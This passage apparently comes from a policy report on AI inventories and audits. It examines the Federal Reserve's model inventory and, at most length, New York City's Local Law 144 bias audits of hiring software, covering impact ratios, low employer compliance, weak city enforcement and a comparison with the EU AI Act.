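| Who can read it | The bank and its supervisors | The public, apart from exempt uses | The company |

There is no good public evidence that banks' lists are more accurate than agencies' lists. Examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential, so outsiders can't count the errors as GAO did for agencies. Agencies could have an advantage because they publish their lists, so journalists and researchers can notice a missing system that an examiner would overlook.

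The Federal Reserve's own models are a useful test because the staff who used them supervised banks under SR 11-7 but had no bank examiner checking their own work. The models help supervisors decide which banks need closer attention. A committee had agreed to follow SR 11-7's principles as far as possible. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General reported the results in *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022).

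The committee kept two inventories, and neither met the guidance. One left out a whole group of models and had not been updated since October 2020. The committee was responsible for the list, but no individual was assigned to maintain it. By July 2022, only two of the 11 models in use had gone through both the committee's review and an independent validation, and seven had gone through neither. The committee's members were volunteers with other main jobs, and they had a backlog of older models.

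These supervisors knew what a good inventory looked like, so a shortage of staff time and the lack of a named owner explain the result better than ignorance does. Both problems are common in private companies. The inspector general's visit led the Federal Reserve to accept every recommendation and promise most of the changes for early 2023. This is only one case, but it suggests that a written standard is much less effective unless someone comes to check.

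Most US companies outside banking have no duty to keep an AI inventory and no examiner to inspect it, apart from special cases such as New York City's rules on hiring software. In Deloitte's 2019 survey, about 34% of companies using AI reported having a formal inventory. Of the 22 agencies in GAO's review that were covered by the 2020 order, 20 produced an inventory and the other two said they had no AI to list. The groups differ in many ways, but a duty probably does lead more organizations to produce inventories. It did much less to make them accurate, since 15 of the 20 had gaps or errors.

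A company can check its own AI inventory without waiting for a regulator. Its internal auditors could search invoices and other records until they have found 30 AI systems, then look for each one on the inventory. If ten are missing, the inventory may cover only about two thirds of the systems the company runs. This estimate would be rough, because some systems are easier to find in these records than others. The auditors could also add the ten missing systems to the inventory.

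## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission yearly audits of some AI hiring tools and publish the results. The audits look for discrimination by comparing how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, so they would not have found the missing security check that exposed applicants' records at McHire. The law is still useful evidence of how private companies respond to required audits when, unlike banks, they have no visiting examiners. Researchers found that most of the employers they checked had published no audit.

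### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and its final rules cover software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) only began enforcing it on 5 July, according to a guide by the department.

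The law covers a tool that scores applicants only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer ranks applicants by giving 40% of the weight to an AI score, 35% to experience and 25% to a written test. If the employer changes the weights to 35% for the AI score and 40% for experience, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same. Many employers have no written weights, and if an employer says its recruiters treat the score as just one factor among several, an outsider can't easily check.

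An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have completed a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on the employment section of its website, along with the date it began using the tool.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

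The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. Employers may share an audit of the same tool, but an employer that already uses it must contribute its own data.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use counts as a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year could cost about $547,000, plus fines for missing notices.

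### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 women and 300 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 women (30%) and 120 men (40%). The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75.

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. In the example, the ratio would have been 0.80 if four more women had succeeded. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

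The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial or ethnic group and for each combination of race and sex. Some groups are small. In an example in the city's rules, a tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, which gave a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio above 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

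If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large difference in selection rates. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, it selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women, for a ratio of 0.25. The minimum audit would not show this difference. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that employers often set different cut-off scores for the same kind of tool.

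### What 391 employers had published

In September 2023, *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) reported finding five companies' audit results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes a larger search that autumn, in which 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

They found 18 employers with a published audit (5%) and 13 with a notice (3%). Only 11 had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

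The sample came mainly from employers that hired Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. Wright and colleagues also included employers whose audits they had found in an earlier search, which probably made the share with an audit higher than in a random sample. But the students could have missed some documents. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check the findings, two supplied audits that the search had missed.

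Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why they found no audit report for the other 373 employers, and only some of those reasons would mean an employer broke the law.

| Possible reason | Would it break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no AI hiring tool | No |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
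| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It paid for an audit but decided not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the rules require a conspicuous place |

Researchers use the term "null compliance" when outsiders can count the employers that publish an audit but can't tell how many others should have published one.

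Twenty-six employers replied to Consumer Reports, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, since an employer may not use hiring software or may give its score little weight. These replies are weak evidence about the employers that did not respond, because an employer that knows it is breaking the law has little reason to answer.

One employer said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law clearly changed that company's behaviour, though applicants are better off only if its recruiters are fairer than the software. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

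A year later, published audits were still scarce. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, according to an industry report they cite. Some of the companies without a published audit may not have needed one, either because their software only stores applications or because they don't hire in the city.

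The yearly renewal may be a better test, because these employers had already published one audit. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool, and an audit from December 2023 would still have been valid when the search ended. Even so, the missing renewals suggest that some employers treated the audit as a one-time task.

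### What the published audits leave out

The audits that Wright and colleagues collected look favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations), and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

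Many of the ratios are also uncertain because some applicants hadn't stated their race or sex in 83% of the audits. Suppose that, in the example of 200 women and 300 men, another 100 applicants had not given their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 20% and their ratio 0.50. If the tool advanced them all instead, the rate would be 53% and the ratio 1.33, meaning women were selected at a higher rate than men.

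Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits included no real applicants. Employers may use test data if they don't have enough results of their own, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one, the auditor generated fake scores with a random number function. Because those scores didn't come from the tool, the audit can't show whether the tool is fair. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team has published its data and code, so others can check these findings.

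Some auditors have also criticised the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe problems with the required data, the groups covered and the impact ratio. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software for these audits, so the company could gain from broader requirements. But auditors interviewed for another study had similar complaints, including that they struggled to get the data they needed and that employers had too much room to choose favourable data.

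### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One company could account for several violations, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved.

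The sample also excluded employers that had published no audit. The department took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. These companies had made the most visible effort to comply. Employers could avoid this kind of review by not publishing an audit.

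The department mostly waited for complaints, but complaints did not reliably reach it. When the state's auditors phoned the city's public hotline to test it, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants may also not know they have anything to complain about, because an employer that ignores the law may not tell them that software scored them.

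In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That isn't very reassuring, since it had hardly looked for them. It also said that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to improve how it handles complaints, monitor the yearly audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found.

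Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to start investigations on its own, while Timko and Schmidt report that it may enforce the law proactively but rarely does. The department read 32 published audits without needing a complaint, so it could at least have searched more employers' websites.

The department has since become more active, at first mainly on other subjects. A new mayor and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, took office in January 2026 and began with hidden fees and subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed decisions made by algorithms among the department's priorities and reported that the department had more money and staff. WilmerHale advises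 companies to inventory their hiring tools, and DLA Piper gives similar advice. Both firms benefit if employers expect tougher enforcement, but the extra staff could help the department check employers that have published nothing.

The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The study could help show how many employers use the tools, depending on what the researchers ask.

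### Why an employer might not publish its audit

An audit can produce evidence against the company that paid for it. US civil rights law can hold an employer liable for disparate impact, where a hiring practice puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios that a rejected applicant's lawyer would want to calculate. Wright and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers may therefore consider it safer to break the local law than to publish a bad result.

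Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had removed an audit with low ratios for two groups. The employer didn't reply when they asked, and it may have stopped using the tool.

DLA Piper recommends that employers consider a "privileged review" of their existing audits with outside lawyers. Legal privilege can keep a lawyer's advice confidential in a later lawsuit. The recommendation is ordinary legal caution, but it shows that companies have reason to worry about who will read the audit findings.

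Suppose, as an invented example, that an audit costs $20,000 and that publishing a bad result raises the chance of a $1 million discrimination claim from 1% to 6%. That adds $50,000 in expected losses, so obeying the law costs the employer $70,000. If the fine for publishing nothing is $100,000, the employer saves money by not publishing unless its chance of paying the fine is above 70%. Even with the maximum fine of about $547,000 for a year, not publishing saves money unless that chance is above about 13%. As with a security test that delays a launch, the least expensive choice for the company may not be the best one for the people affected.

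How rarely the city fines companies is probably a bigger problem than the size of the fines. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost much more than the local fines, but the settlement they cite was $365,000, paid by a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants. That is less than the maximum fine for a year, though it excludes the company's legal costs, and a case with more applicants could cost far more. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. The state's auditors found that enforcement actions had been rare.

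Fear of lawsuits doesn't fully explain employers' behaviour, because some published unfavourable audits. Gerchick and colleagues found a low ratio in more than half of the published audits. Some employers may have decided that a low ratio for a very small group was unlikely to lead to a claim. Others may have published simply because the law required it.

The legal risk may also be changing. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against disparate impact. Burrows, who used to chair the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, opposes this. Less federal enforcement could make employers more willing to publish audit results, but the Civil Rights Act still contains the protection, and applicants can still sue.

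The same fear could discourage security tests, because a report listing a fault the company never fixed would look bad after a leak. The effect is probably weaker, since companies rarely have to publish these reports and can often add a missing access control quickly. Making a hiring tool treat groups more equally may take much longer.

### How the European Union's rules differ

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares New York's law with the European Union's AI Act and notes that the Act treats AI for recruitment as high-risk. A tool that profiles applicants is high-risk regardless of how much weight recruiters give its score, so employers have less room to decide that the rules don't apply. Suppliers must test their systems, manage the risks, protect the systems against attacks, and keep technical documentation and logs. These duties were due to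 apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. Breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But suppliers of hiring systems can generally assess their own compliance without an outside auditor, so the Act's effect will depend largely on whether national authorities check their work.
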